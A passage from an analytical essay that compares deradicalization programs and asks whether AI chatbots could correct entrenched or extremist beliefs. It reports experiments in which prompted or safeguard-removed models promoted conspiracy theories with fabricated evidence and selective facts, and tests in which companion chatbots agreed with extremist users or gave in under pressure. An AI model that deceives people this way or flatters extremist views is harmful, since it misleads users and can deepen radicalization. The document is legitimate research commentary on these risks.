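| EXIT-Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: the whole ideology | No, but his freedom does not depend on it | Partly |
| Britain | No: possible recall to prison | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Partly: the Parole Board can review a recall | Partly |
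| Saudi Arabia | No: time in prison | Partly: counselors denied working for the ministry in charge | Partly: debate, but in detention | No: also a peaceful critic | No | Partly: he can argue, but must pass an exam |
| Sri Lanka | No: custody or prosecution | Yes | Partly: mostly job training, with reports of torture in the wider system | Partly: anyone officials linked to the Tigers | No | Little debate took place |
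| South Korea | No: longer detention and beatings | Yes | No | No: communism as such | No | No |
| Xinjiang | No: continued detention | Partly: officials called it job training | No | No: prayer and veils | No | No |

EXIT fails two of the tests outright, but its clients can leave at any time. If EXIT asks a client to give up too much, or misjudges his progress, he loses only its help. The same failures would be serious in a prison, so a program that punishes refusal needs to do much better on the other tests, especially independent review.

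South Korea's system for converting prisoners passes only the test of openness. Prisoners knew exactly who wanted them to convert, but a jailer can easily meet that standard. Hiding who is behind the persuasion matters much more when people are free to ignore it.

No program in the table clearly passes the last test. Even in al-Hitar's debates, where detainees could in principle get the law changed, they had to sign a renunciation to be released. EXIT's staff won't reconsider whether racism is wrong, and they shouldn't. But staff can be firm about that and still admit that they have misjudged a client or mistaken an ordinary political view for extremism.

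No ruling ranks the tests. The strongest case for an absolute ban is against using isolation, exhaustion or fear, because the person's agreement is then no evidence that the reasons were good. The psychologist and psychiatrist at the Catalan hotel did not make up for its boarded-up windows. A penalty for refusing is easier to defend if a court has convicted the person of violence, the course deals with that violence, and someone other than the counselor decides what happens to him. Britain's program comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions for convicts on probation, but less close for people who must see a mentor because the government suspects them.

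### Children and hidden persuaders

Children do not fit easily into the first test, since parents and schools routinely make them listen to things. The law treated Scott's brothers, who were 13 and 16, differently from him because they were minors. According to accounts of the case, Ross's team locked them in a basement and argued with them for several days until they gave up their beliefs. Their mother had the authority to take them out of a church, but that doesn't make locking up a 13-year-old a fair way to persuade him, especially since he is probably easier to frighten than an adult. In Singapore, the government put a 14-year-old under a Restriction Order, so his parents' authority cannot justify it. Independent review matters more in his case because he is less able than an adult to object for himself.

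EXIT's 2011 T-shirt campaign passes most of the tests but fails the one on openness. Nobody pressured the young men at the festival or judged them afterwards, but they did not know the shirts came from EXIT until they washed them. The festival organizer had more reason to complain, because EXIT tricked him into handing out its advertising.

Still, a wearer had to read EXIT's name before he could respond to the offer, so the shirt worked only after the deception ended. If EXIT's staff had instead spent months in a chat group posing as neo-Nazis, feeding doubts to the others and never revealing themselves, the method would have worked only as long as the others did not know who was talking to them. It would fail the test badly even if every doubt was well founded.

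Governments have a strong motive to use the second kind of method. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reported in 2025 that online efforts to counter extremism often lack credibility with the people they are meant to reach, especially when a state sponsors them. Officials may conclude that they should hide the sponsor. But if people would stop listening once they learned that the state was behind a message, hiding its role deprives them of a fact they would have used to judge the message.

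## How far can conversations with AI change entrenched beliefs?

In the usual experiment, a person names a conspiracy theory he believes, a language model answers his reasons for believing it, and within minutes his confidence drops by between 7 and 17 points out of 100. Most participants still lean towards believing the theory afterwards, but the drop is large for beliefs that many psychologists thought no brief argument could shift.

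Much of this research comes from one team, led by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Their *Human-AI dialogue research* lists the team's studies of similar conversations about climate change, HPV vaccination and charitable giving. Independent tests of their method therefore matter more than usual.

### One conversation, step by step

*Just the Facts* (2026), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, follows the procedure that the three introduced two years earlier:

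1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory he finds convincing and explains why.
2. On the next page he sets out the evidence, events, sources or personal experiences that led him to it.
3. A language model condenses his answers into a single statement.
4. He rates his confidence in the statement, from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).
5. The researchers assign him at random to a conversation with a model that argues against his theory, or to a control conversation about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.
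6. He rates the same statement again.

If a participant thinks NASA faked the moon landings because the flag seems to wave in the pictures, the model might reply that a horizontal rod held out the top edge of the Apollo flag, and that thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for more than fifty years. Models made both points in the experiments. Each conversation includes three messages from the model.

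The researchers include a control conversation because ratings change on their own. People who happen to give an unusually high rating the first time tend to give a lower one the second time, whatever happens in between. The researchers also exclude people whose answer does not describe a conspiracy theory and people who rate their own theory below 50.

### The 2024 result and its correction

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggested that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories might have failed because the counterevidence was too weak and too general. A model trained on a great deal of text can respond to each person's specific reasons. In two experiments with about 2,000 believers, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo lowered belief by about 20 percent, and the effect persisted two months later. Belief in unrelated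 conspiracy theories also fell a little.

The 20 percent drop is relative to the starting rating, so a typical rating fell from around 80 to the mid-60s. It does not mean that one believer in five gave up their theory.

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a file-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers supplied corrected results, which they said matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, and *Science* was evaluating them. In September the researchers added corrected files to the study's public archive, *Data from* (2024).

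The correction does not seem to threaten the main finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Later experiments by the original team, with other models and new participants, found drops in belief of similar size.

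### Taking the conversation apart

The 2024 experiments did not establish why the conversations worked. People might defer to a machine that seems neutral and well informed, respond to being listened to, or get worn down by long replies. Writing out their evidence just before the first rating might also distort the ratings. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested these explanations by removing one feature at a time and checking whether the effect shrank.

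Their Study 1 had 1,290 participants, who talked to GPT-4. They began with an average rating of about 82.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The researchers tell participants beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
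| The AI has instructions to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| The AI has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Participants rate the belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| The rated statement leaves out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |

Only banning the model from using evidence made a clear difference, and belief then fell about a third as much as in the standard conversation. The model relied instead on stories, analogies and emotional appeals. In 91 percent of these conversations, its first message asked the participant to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of September 11 and the first responders. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

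Friendliness seems to have mattered little. When the model was instructed only to inform, it dropped most of its rapport-building, such as validating the participant's feelings and looking for common ground, and belief fell just as far. This is surprising given how heavily staff in the human programs depend on trust, but their clients are deciding whether to confide in someone who may report on them. A participant in an online study has much less to confide and can judge the point about the flagpole without liking whoever makes it.

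In Study 2, which had 903 participants and used the newer model GPT-5.2, belief fell 14.6 points after the standard conversation and only 1.4 in the control group, so ordinary drift explains very little of the effect. The two studies allow only a loose comparison of how persuasive GPT-5.2 and GPT-4 are, because they screened people differently and recruited a different mix of Democrats and Republicans.

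Some participants in Study 2 got a single message answering their own reasons for their belief, with no chance to reply. Their belief fell 11.8 points, and the researchers estimate that the message had 79 percent of the conversation's effect.

Who delivers the arguments also matters less than one might expect. In an experiment with 955 people reported in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), belief fell by a comparable amount whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. People who trust AI more change their minds somewhat more, but in pooled data from three experiments the effect was still 10.7 points among those with low trust.

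All this suggests that people changed their ratings because they read reasons relevant to their beliefs. Costello and colleagues also conclude that a human with the same evidence might do about as well as the AI.

### What the comparisons could have missed

There is good evidence that the reasons given in the conversations caused the effect, but weaker evidence that nothing else contributed. Study 1 had between 127 and 164 people in each altered version. With groups of that size, the researchers had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference from the standard conversation only if it was at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the effect. They would usually have missed a change that reduced the effect by a quarter.

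Among people whom the researchers warned that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell 1.8 points less than in the standard conversation. The plausible range for that difference runs from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more, so the warning could have made no difference or could have halved the effect.

The researchers also estimated the probability that each version kept at least half of the standard effect. It was 97 percent or higher for every version except the one without evidence. This gives them some confidence that the effect can be large without secrecy, a friendly tone or long replies, although these features may still add to it.

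The warning was also mild. Participants learned that an AI would try to persuade them, in a study that presumably looked like academic research. The warning made no mention of a police force or a ministry. A government would need a different experiment to find out whether disclosing its role would make the AI much less persuasive.

Another problem is that the ban on evidence removed specific facts, citations of sources and logical rebuttals all at once, so nobody knows which of them changed people's beliefs. Halving the length of the replies did not make them detectably less persuasive, so one or two well-chosen facts may account for most of the effect. But the researchers never varied the quality of the evidence while holding everything else fixed.

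### Antisemitic theories

Belief in a faked moon landing is very different from the beliefs that exit programs deal with. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied beliefs closer to those in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. The ADL, an American organization that opposes antisemitism, supported the research and announced the results in November 2025 (ADL, 2025). The 1,224 participants were American adults who believed at least one of six theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events or that historical evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable.

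Some participants discussed their belief with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had instructed to argue against it. Others discussed working from home. The researchers told another group, without offering any arguments, that AI had identified their belief as a dangerous conspiracy theory.

The argument with Claude lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the conversation about working from home, and by 9.3 points more than the bare label did. Participants who only wanted to please the researchers had as much reason to back down after the label as after the argument, so most of the effect can't come from people guessing what the researchers wanted to hear.

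The participants' reasons varied widely. Of the claims they made in support of the "Great Replacement," the theory that someone is deliberately replacing white Christians with other people, 60 percent came from only one participant each. A leaflet answering the most common arguments would have missed most of what these people thought. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 named his manifesto after the theory, so on this topic the experiments did address the ideology of violent extremists.

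About five weeks later, 896 participants answered the questions again. Among those who had argued with Claude, average belief had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, then risen to 70.3 by the follow-up. Because belief in the control group also declined over those weeks, the gap between the groups narrowed, and the researchers estimate that about half of the original effect remained.

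The conversations did not change how warmly participants felt towards Jews on average. But among the 266 who started with an unfavorable view, warmth ratings rose 7.3 points more than in the control group. Claude had argued about facts, not about how anyone should feel, so some of the hostility may have rested on the false beliefs. Five weeks later, a simple comparison of the groups no longer showed a significant difference in these participants' feelings, though a modest difference would be hard to detect with so few people.

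Claude's arguments were also less effective with the quarter of participants who believed the six theories most strongly overall. Those participants still shifted their views, but they are the ones most like the people in exit programs.

### Theories about last week's news

When a conspiracy theory is old, a model can draw on existing rebuttals. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method on new theories, when hardly any rebuttals existed. One experiment, in the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, included 472 people who believed a conspiracy theory about the shooting. Another, about a week after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, included 1,042 people who believed one about his death.

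In both experiments, belief fell by about 7 points more than in a control conversation, roughly half the effect seen for established theories. A list of fifteen checked facts lowered belief less than the conversation did. After the Trump shooting, when little was known about the gunman, the model more often urged caution and told people to look for credible sources.

In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly told participants that nobody had murdered him, probably because its training data ended before the shooting. The researchers kept these conversations in the analysis, and excluding them made no real difference to the immediate results. Anyone using a model to correct beliefs during a crisis would still have to expect it to dispute some true ones. Costello and colleagues also point out that some unfolding events might turn out to be actual conspiracies.

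Researchers also tested whether the conversations made people more skeptical of later conspiracy theories, with mixed results. Two months after the Trump experiment, a second man was charged with trying to assassinate him, and participants who had argued with the model had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden. But the Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later.

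The Kirk experiment also included four questions about political violence, such as whether members of the participant's own party were justified in using it. The conversation had no effect on the answers. Average support was about 12 out of 100 in both the treated and control groups, so it had little room to fall.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

In the experiments so far, researchers instructed the model to argue against theories that are almost certainly false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether it mattered that the model argued for the truth. They recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, with an average rating of about 55, and randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. The prompts allowed the model to lie.

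The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued for it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o produced much the same result.

One participant in the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o began 49 percent sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. After the model gave him fabricated evidence, he was 99 percent sure and wrote about standing up to people in power. The researchers had arranged a second conversation to correct the false claims for everyone the model had misled, and after his, he was 10 percent sure. On average, these corrections left participants less convinced than they had been before the first conversation.

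People rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger than the truthful model's and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to it. This was probably partly because it agreed with something they already half believed. So a person's satisfaction with such a conversation, like the gratitude of some people who went through deprogramming, is poor evidence that it left them better informed.

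The result also complicates the finding that reasons are what change people's beliefs. People respond to statements that look like relevant evidence, and when they get about a dozen checkable claims in a few minutes, they have no practical way to tell which are true. A conversation can therefore look like an appeal to someone's reason and still depend on his inability to check the claims. So the size of a change in belief is not evidence that the institution behind the model is right.

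There were some signs that the truth had an advantage. Arguments against a theory changed belief by 40 points or more in 16 percent of people, compared with 7 percent for arguments in its favor. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by about 11 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it after starting to present accurate facts.

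When it did try, it still misled people while saying little that was false, by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Fact-checking each sentence would not catch this.

In the last experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four newer models with their normal safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed instructions to promote the theory, and belief in it rose by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused and argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Whether a model will spread falsehoods on request evidently depends on its developer's choices, and someone determined to spread them can pick a different model.

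These participants were undecided, so the numbers are not evidence that a model can turn a firm skeptic into a believer, or that it could as easily push a committed believer further.

### Political opinions

Most people who worry about governments using AI to correct beliefs have political opinions in mind, rather than beliefs about the moon landings. Models can also persuade people on political subjects. In January 2026, Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда* (roughly, "AI bots have become frighteningly good at political propaganda") summarized in Bulgarian a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson about two large studies. In one, researchers at Oxford and the London School of Economics tested 19 models on nearly 80,000 people, on subjects such as health funding and immigration.

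A model told to concentrate on facts and information made about 25 claims in a ten-minute conversation, which made it more persuasive but less accurate. In the case Olson cites, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent when the model had to provide a lot of information. The changes of opinion were still detectable a month later. In the other study, chatbots were about ten times as effective as television advertising and other traditional media at changing people's opinion of a political candidate.

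A 200-word political text written by AI was not very persuasive in the Oxford and London study, unlike the single message in *Just the Facts*. This is most likely because that message responded to what the participant had just written, while the political text seems to have been the same for everyone.

Other political research also finds that persuasion depends on facts, or what look like facts. Costello and colleagues cite experiments during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which AI canvassers lost most of their persuasiveness when the researchers barred them from making factual claims. But facts don't settle a question like how many immigrants to admit, and accurate claims can support several sides. An institution that used a model to change people's views on such a question could choose facts to support any side, and would be changing beliefs it disagreed with rather than correcting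 errors.

### From survey volunteers to violent extremists

None of these experiments recruited members of violent movements or people whom the authorities had identified as violent extremists. We can only infer how well the results would apply to these groups, and there are reasons to expect smaller effects.

The participants were paid volunteers on American survey platforms. They signed up without knowing that the subject was conspiracy theories, which is a strength because the study did not selectively attract people who wanted someone to argue with them. The researchers excluded 1,828 of the 3,988 people who entered Study 1 of *Just the Facts* because those people did not describe a conspiracy belief. The rest were ordinary people with a theory they found convincing, but presumably few had built their lives around it.

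Belief still fell when a theory mattered a great deal to someone's view of the world, though perhaps by less. In Study 2 the effect was 9.8 points for these people and 14.7 for everyone else, a gap that could be chance. Among the quarter of participants whose theories had the most support from people close to them, belief fell by 7.3 points relative to the control group, against about 13 overall, but the study was again too small to establish a real difference. People who had already heard the counterarguments and thought them weak also moved less. The typical EXIT-Germany client, with five to ten years in the scene and friends who all share the ideology, would have all three factors working against change.

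Participants faced no consequences for changing their minds, since they only moved a slider on a screen and nobody they knew found out. Someone in Megan Phelps-Roper's position, who would lose her family if she changed her mind, might never take in even an excellent answer to every claim.

Extremists' beliefs are also only partly about facts. Felix Benneckenstein came to deny the Holocaust, and a model could have answered him with documents. It could do much less with the prisoner Andrew Silke quotes, who had given up violence as a method but still thought his cause was moral. Someone who thinks God requires an Islamic state may not be mistaken about any facts. A model might argue with him from scripture, as the Yemeni judge Hamoud al-Hitar did with his detainees, but that would be a different kind of conversation from those in these experiments. The best sign so far that correcting facts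 can change attitudes is that people who had disliked Jews came to feel slightly warmer towards them.

The experiments mostly recorded ratings, not conduct. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came closest to measuring conduct when they had participants write a social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and say how likely they would be to share it. After the model had argued against the theory, the share of participants willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. The three models that complied with instructions to promote a theory raised that share by only 4 to 9 points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. But nobody published these posts, and posting is very different from committing violence.

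People also have to be willing to talk. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during the conversation about the shooting and 3 during the one about cats and dogs, though the first group was only about twice as large. The researchers counted everyone who quit as unchanged. Outside a paid study, someone who distrusts the government and technology companies may never start a conversation like this.

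A trial that measured extremists' beliefs could be small. With the usual 80 percent power, researchers would need about 40 people in each group to detect an effect as large as the one in the antisemitism experiment, and about 150 to detect one half that size. Britain's Desistance and Disengagement Programme had 199 active participants in 2025/26, so the smaller trial would be feasible in a single country. But some participants would have reason to tell a model that it had convinced them even if it hadn't.

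## Which features would an AI counterpart share with each kind of program?

Several organizations are building chatbots for people drawn to extremism, and one company has already tried its chatbot on former terrorists. The same conversation with one of these chatbots could resemble a call to EXIT-Germany or a prison session, depending on who starts it and what happens to the person afterwards.

### What organizations are building

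ThroughLine, a small company in New Zealand, finds human help for chatbot users in crisis. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired it. When a chatbot detects that a user may be at risk of self-harm or domestic violence, for example, ThroughLine matches them with a nearby service from its network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries.

In April 2026 ThroughLine's founder, the former youth worker Elliot Taylor, said he wanted to cover violent extremism too, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*. The new tool would probably combine a chatbot trained to respond to people who show signs of extremism with referrals to mental health services. ThroughLine was testing the technology but had set no release date. It was also discussing guidance from the Christchurch Call, an initiative that governments and technology companies joined after the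 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. Taylor had not decided whether the tool would alert the authorities to dangerous users.

Since 2015, the French center CAPRI has advised families worried about a relative's radicalization, and it now also runs a chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention* (Champion, 2026) reports that about 50 people use the chatbot each month and that about ten of them genuinely need help. The chatbot answers questions, makes no diagnoses and refers serious cases to professionals, so it mainly helps the staff find those ten people.

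Aldous, a chatbot from the company Mythos Labs, is closer to the counseling programs. In 2025, 52 former members of the Islamic State, Jemaah Islamiyah and another Indonesian group had access to it through WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger during rehabilitation programs in Indonesia and the Philippines. It talks with them about what drew them to violence, and it writes risk assessments and psychological profiles for the staff. Participants knew that program administrators would see everything they wrote, but 80 percent chose to use it.

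According to Mythos Labs, 61 percent of participants showed a lower level of risk after three months and none showed a higher one. If Aldous assessed these levels itself, the counselor was evaluating its own work. The improvement is also surprisingly fast, since most clients of the Australian program in Victoria showed no substantial progress for at least three years. Champion, who has worked with people convicted of terrorism in France, warns that company figures like these often come from small samples that outsiders cannot check, and that some participants may conceal their views.

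### How ordinary chatbots respond to extremist ideas

Many people who would never contact an exit program already use a chatbot, so it matters how ordinary chatbots respond when someone brings up extremist ideas. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested ten of them. Analysts posed as users who were curious about antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, already held such views, or wanted to act on them. Each conversation had ten prompts, and the study collected 1,800 responses in all. The analysts rated the risk of each response from 1 (none) to 5 (critical).

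Grok, Claude and ChatGPT challenged the user and added guidance or sources of support in 72 to 76 percent of their responses. Nomi and Replika, companion apps marketed as friends or partners, most often agreed with the user uncritically, in 49 and 42 percent of their responses respectively. Arya, a chatbot from the far-right-friendly social network Gab, gave high-risk responses 162 times out of 180. Among the other nine chatbots, about one response in 30 was high-risk, and the average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 over a conversation. Only Claude consistently calmed conversations while recognizing where the user might be heading.

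The comparison is a little unfair to the companion apps, because the researchers set up their characters to be "edgy," "judgement-free" and "unafraid to speak the truth." The tests are good evidence of what these chatbots tell people, but they don't show whether anyone becomes more or less extreme after reading it, because the users were analysts playing a part.

The Christchurch Call Foundation and the Canadian organization Digital Public Square have built a similar test, called Elevate. Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that Elevate's creators write messages that a person vulnerable to radicalization might send, simulate whole conversations, and have experts check both. Mackenzie Rice, an adviser at the foundation, reports results for 11 chatbots in The Wayfinder's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*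 The most popular models almost never encouraged a user's extremist grievances, but some smaller and open-source models did worse.

The chatbots also had to direct people to professional help if they showed persistent distress, fantasized about mass violence or said they intended to commit it. Rice's team left this criterion out of the pass rate because neither human nor AI judges could apply it consistently. That is a problem for a tool like ThroughLine's, which relies on software to decide when to redirect someone. If trained judges disagree about whether a person in a written conversation needed help, it's unclear what the software should learn to detect.

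### What AI would share with exit programs

A chatbot can be as private and voluntary as an exit program, and it takes less courage to contact. Callers to EXIT-Germany have to speak to someone their comrades consider a traitor and describe their crimes. Taylor told Reuters that people in distress tend to share things online that they would be too embarrassed to tell a person. Someone who is only beginning to doubt can ask a chatbot one question and stop there.

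EXIT deals with a client's safety before his ideology. A chatbot can explain how to get a new address or police protection but cannot arrange either. It also can't go bowling with a client or introduce him to an employer. Champion thinks that rebuilding ties with family and friends is central to rehabilitation and that automated technologies cannot replicate it. An AI could give someone reasons to leave, but little of the practical and social help he would need if leaving meant losing everyone he knows.

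Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that the success of ThroughLine's tool may depend on the quality of the follow-up and on how well the services that receive the referrals address the problem. Some countries have no exit program, and Germany's EXIT takes on only a few dozen new people a year. A chatbot that reached a large share of Germany's neo-Nazis could send EXIT far more people than its caseworkers could help.

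ThroughLine's tool would also differ from EXIT in who makes first contact. EXIT waits for a person to call and treats the call as the first sign that he is sincere, while a user redirected by software has given no such sign.

CAPRI's chatbot has more in common with the Norwegian parent networks of the 1990s. It is meant mainly for families worried about a relative, and its purpose is to keep them talking to that relative. The Christchurch Call's counterterrorism adviser also hoped to offer ThroughLine's tool to parents and gaming forum moderators. If Tore Bjørgo was right that young people often join a group for company and adopt its ideology later, advising a parent may achieve more than arguing with the child.

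### What AI would share with counseling

AI dialogue resembles counseling most in the conversation itself. Hamoud al-Hitar began with what his Yemeni prisoners believed and answered their particular objections. Language models did the same in the experiments on conspiracy theories. A model could draw on much more scripture than most clerics and go over the same verse twenty times without getting annoyed. Saudi officials had to find clerics with the right manner and replace those a detainee disliked, but a model can change its manner on request.

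Giving a model a cleric's standing would be harder. Some of the Australian clients spent up to a year testing whether even a human mentor was sincere. A former militant can truthfully say that he once held the same beliefs and explain what he lost because of them, but a model can't.

*The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026) reports on workshops with people who work to prevent violent extremism. Participants unanimously agreed that chatbots should "facilitate, not replace, human relationships." They worried about who would monitor a chatbot and what would happen to the things people told it. One badly timed message, or learning that a supposed person was an AI, could permanently put someone off seeking help. Although these practitioners may want to defend their own jobs, their worries fit what clients of human programs have said about trust.

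They also did not agree on what values a chatbot should promote. German practitioners described online, international far-right scenes in parts of the west and more traditional local groups in the east, and had no shared rule for when a case becomes serious. A human counselor decides such questions case by case, but whoever writes a chatbot's instructions has to decide them in advance for everyone. Some participants feared that a chatbot built on the norms of rich countries would impose those norms elsewhere.

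The chatbot Aldous both counsels people and helps staff assess them. British facilitators also do both, writing reports that a parole board may read. A facilitator writes down what she remembers and thinks important, but a chatbot can keep every word, including a joke or a passing doubt, and a different official with different priorities could search the record years later. One former Islamic State fighter said he chatted with Aldous "as if he were my friend." He knew that staff could read the chat, but people do not always keep that in mind while talking to a friend.

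### What AI would share with coercive campaigns

An AI system could do several jobs that required large staffs in coercive campaigns. It could use people's data to select them, as the police platform in Xinjiang did. People's messages to a chatbot are better evidence of their opinions than the veils and prayers that Xinjiang officials recorded, so the selection might be more accurate and more dangerous for people whose opinions the government dislikes.

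An AI counterpart could also teach one doctrine to everyone. Since August 2023, Chinese regulations have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values." These rules ensure that an ordinary assistant answers political questions within limits the state has set, though they don't force anybody into a corrective conversation. A person asking for help with homework would receive the approved view without being singled out for correction.

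Finally, an AI counterpart could record what a person says. Vincent's cellmates in China had to do this by hand, but a chatbot does it automatically.

Unlike a coercive program, an AI cannot hold people captive by itself. Vincent could not leave the room or talk to anyone who disagreed with his cellmates. A chatbot user can do both, unless someone with power over him forbids it. Dukić and colleagues worry about a milder form of isolation, in which a lonely person talks mostly to a companion app that agrees with him. In 2021, after exchanging roughly 5,000 messages with a Replika chatbot he called Sarai, a man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Nobody had confined him, and the app was not designed to radicalize anyone.

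### Three ways to correct the same man

Suppose Jonas believes that politicians are deliberately replacing white Germans with migrants. In the first design, he asks a chatbot for the best arguments against this belief. In the second, he complains angrily about migrants to a chatbot, and the company's software flags him and redirects him to a deradicalization chatbot. In the third, he is in prison for setting fire to a migrants' shelter, and he can leave early only if an AI dialogue changes his mind.

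The table applies the six tests that came from court rulings and existing programs. As before, the verdicts are judgments.

| Test | Jonas asks | The platform redirects him | Early release depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can he refuse without penalty? | Yes | Only if he keeps his account and nobody reports him for refusing | Doubtful: he stays in prison longer |
| Does he know who and why? | Mostly: he may not know the model's instructions | Only if the company tells him | Yes |
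| Reasons rather than pressure? | Yes, though he can't easily check them all | Yes, if he can leave | Partly: reasons, but with his freedom at stake |
| Only beliefs tied to violence? | He picks the belief | Depends on what the software flags | Yes, if it keeps to the attack |
| Independent judge and appeal? | He judges for himself | Not unless the company provides them | Not if the AI or its operator decides |
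| Can he answer back and change its view? | Partly | Partly | Partly: disagreeing may count as failure |

The first design has the fewest problems, and its most likely failure is that the chatbot gives in. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes how, when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested Nomi, a user complained about feminism and after ten exchanges the chatbot wrote, "I will no longer defend feminism." A model that can never concede fails the last test, but one that concedes to anyone who keeps pushing is no better, because its concession doesn't show that the user had a good argument. The concession also changes nothing for the next user. For Jonas to correct the system itself, someone at the company would have to read his objection and act on it.

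### When a platform flags someone

The second design, like a counselor looking for liars, has to find a few dangerous people among many harmless ones. Suppose 100 of a platform's million users are drawn to violence. Software that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag about 1,000 harmless people, or about eleven in twelve of the people it redirected. Real software may do worse. Blasiak notes that false positives are common and that most systems classify posts rather than people.

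How much these mistakes matter depends on how the company responds. If Jonas gets an offer of a conversation that he can dismiss, a mistake only irritates him for a moment. If the company closes his account or reports him to the police, a mistake could do serious harm. A company could therefore defensibly use the software to make an offer but not to impose a penalty, even though its accuracy is the same in both cases.

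There is a serious argument for involving the police in some cases. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a Canadian user's account for "gun violence activity and planning." *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) summarizes lawsuits alleging that several employees recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders decided the threat was not imminent and credible and only closed the account. The user opened another account. In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at a secondary school. OpenAI has since said that under its new rules it would refer such an account to the police.

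The software had flagged planning for violence, not an opinion. A company can have a duty to report someone planning to shoot people without having a duty to report someone who believes a racist theory. Varga wants platforms to look across many conversations, and only for "escalation patterns rather than the content of belief." But one of his patterns is a grievance becoming narrower, and software can't detect that without analyzing what the person is aggrieved about. Varga also has a commercial interest in the idea, because his company has developed a product that monitors conversations between people and AI for such signs.

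Taylor has a good reason to prefer redirection to closing accounts. If a chatbot ends the conversation when someone reveals he is in trouble, nobody else knows and he may still have no support. Reuters also cites a 2025 New York University study, which found that heavier moderation had driven sympathizers of militant groups to less regulated services such as Telegram. A redirected user may also leave, especially if he learns that the second chatbot can report him. The designers would have to tell him that in advance, as EXIT tells its callers, and accept that some people they most want to reach will not talk.

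It would also be wrong to switch Jonas to the second chatbot without telling him. He would think he was still talking to a general assistant, when it had instructions to change his beliefs. The experiments suggest that disclosure need not make the arguments much weaker, so the company would gain little from secrecy even if it cared only about persuading him.

### When freedom depends on the result

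In the third design, someone has to decide whether the dialogue succeeded. If the prison uses the before-and-after ratings from the experiments, Jonas only has to move the slider to pass. Survey volunteers had no reason to move it dishonestly, but Jonas would gain months or years of freedom by doing so.

The prison could ask the AI to judge his sincerity instead, but then he would have to perform for the AI. He could practice with another chatbot until his doubts sounded convincing. Human programs did not have this problem because a prisoner could not rehearse with a copy of his counselor. An operator might respond by analyzing his hesitations, typing speed or older messages, which would make the conversation more like an interrogation.

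It would be fairer to require Jonas only to attend, on the same terms as other violent prisoners, and to keep the chat record from the parole board. He would then have less reason to lie.

The same reasoning applies to a suspended account. If a platform suspended Jonas for threatening someone, under rules that apply to everyone, an offer to shorten the suspension in return for a conversation would leave him better off. If it suspended him for his opinion of migration and would restore the account only after he changed his mind, the offer would be a small version of the Korean conversion system. A company isn't bound by the UN covenant on political rights the way a state is, and losing an account is much less serious than losing one's liberty. But if a government told the company whom to suspend, the company could no longer excuse the suspension on the grounds that it isn't a state.

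### What has no precedent

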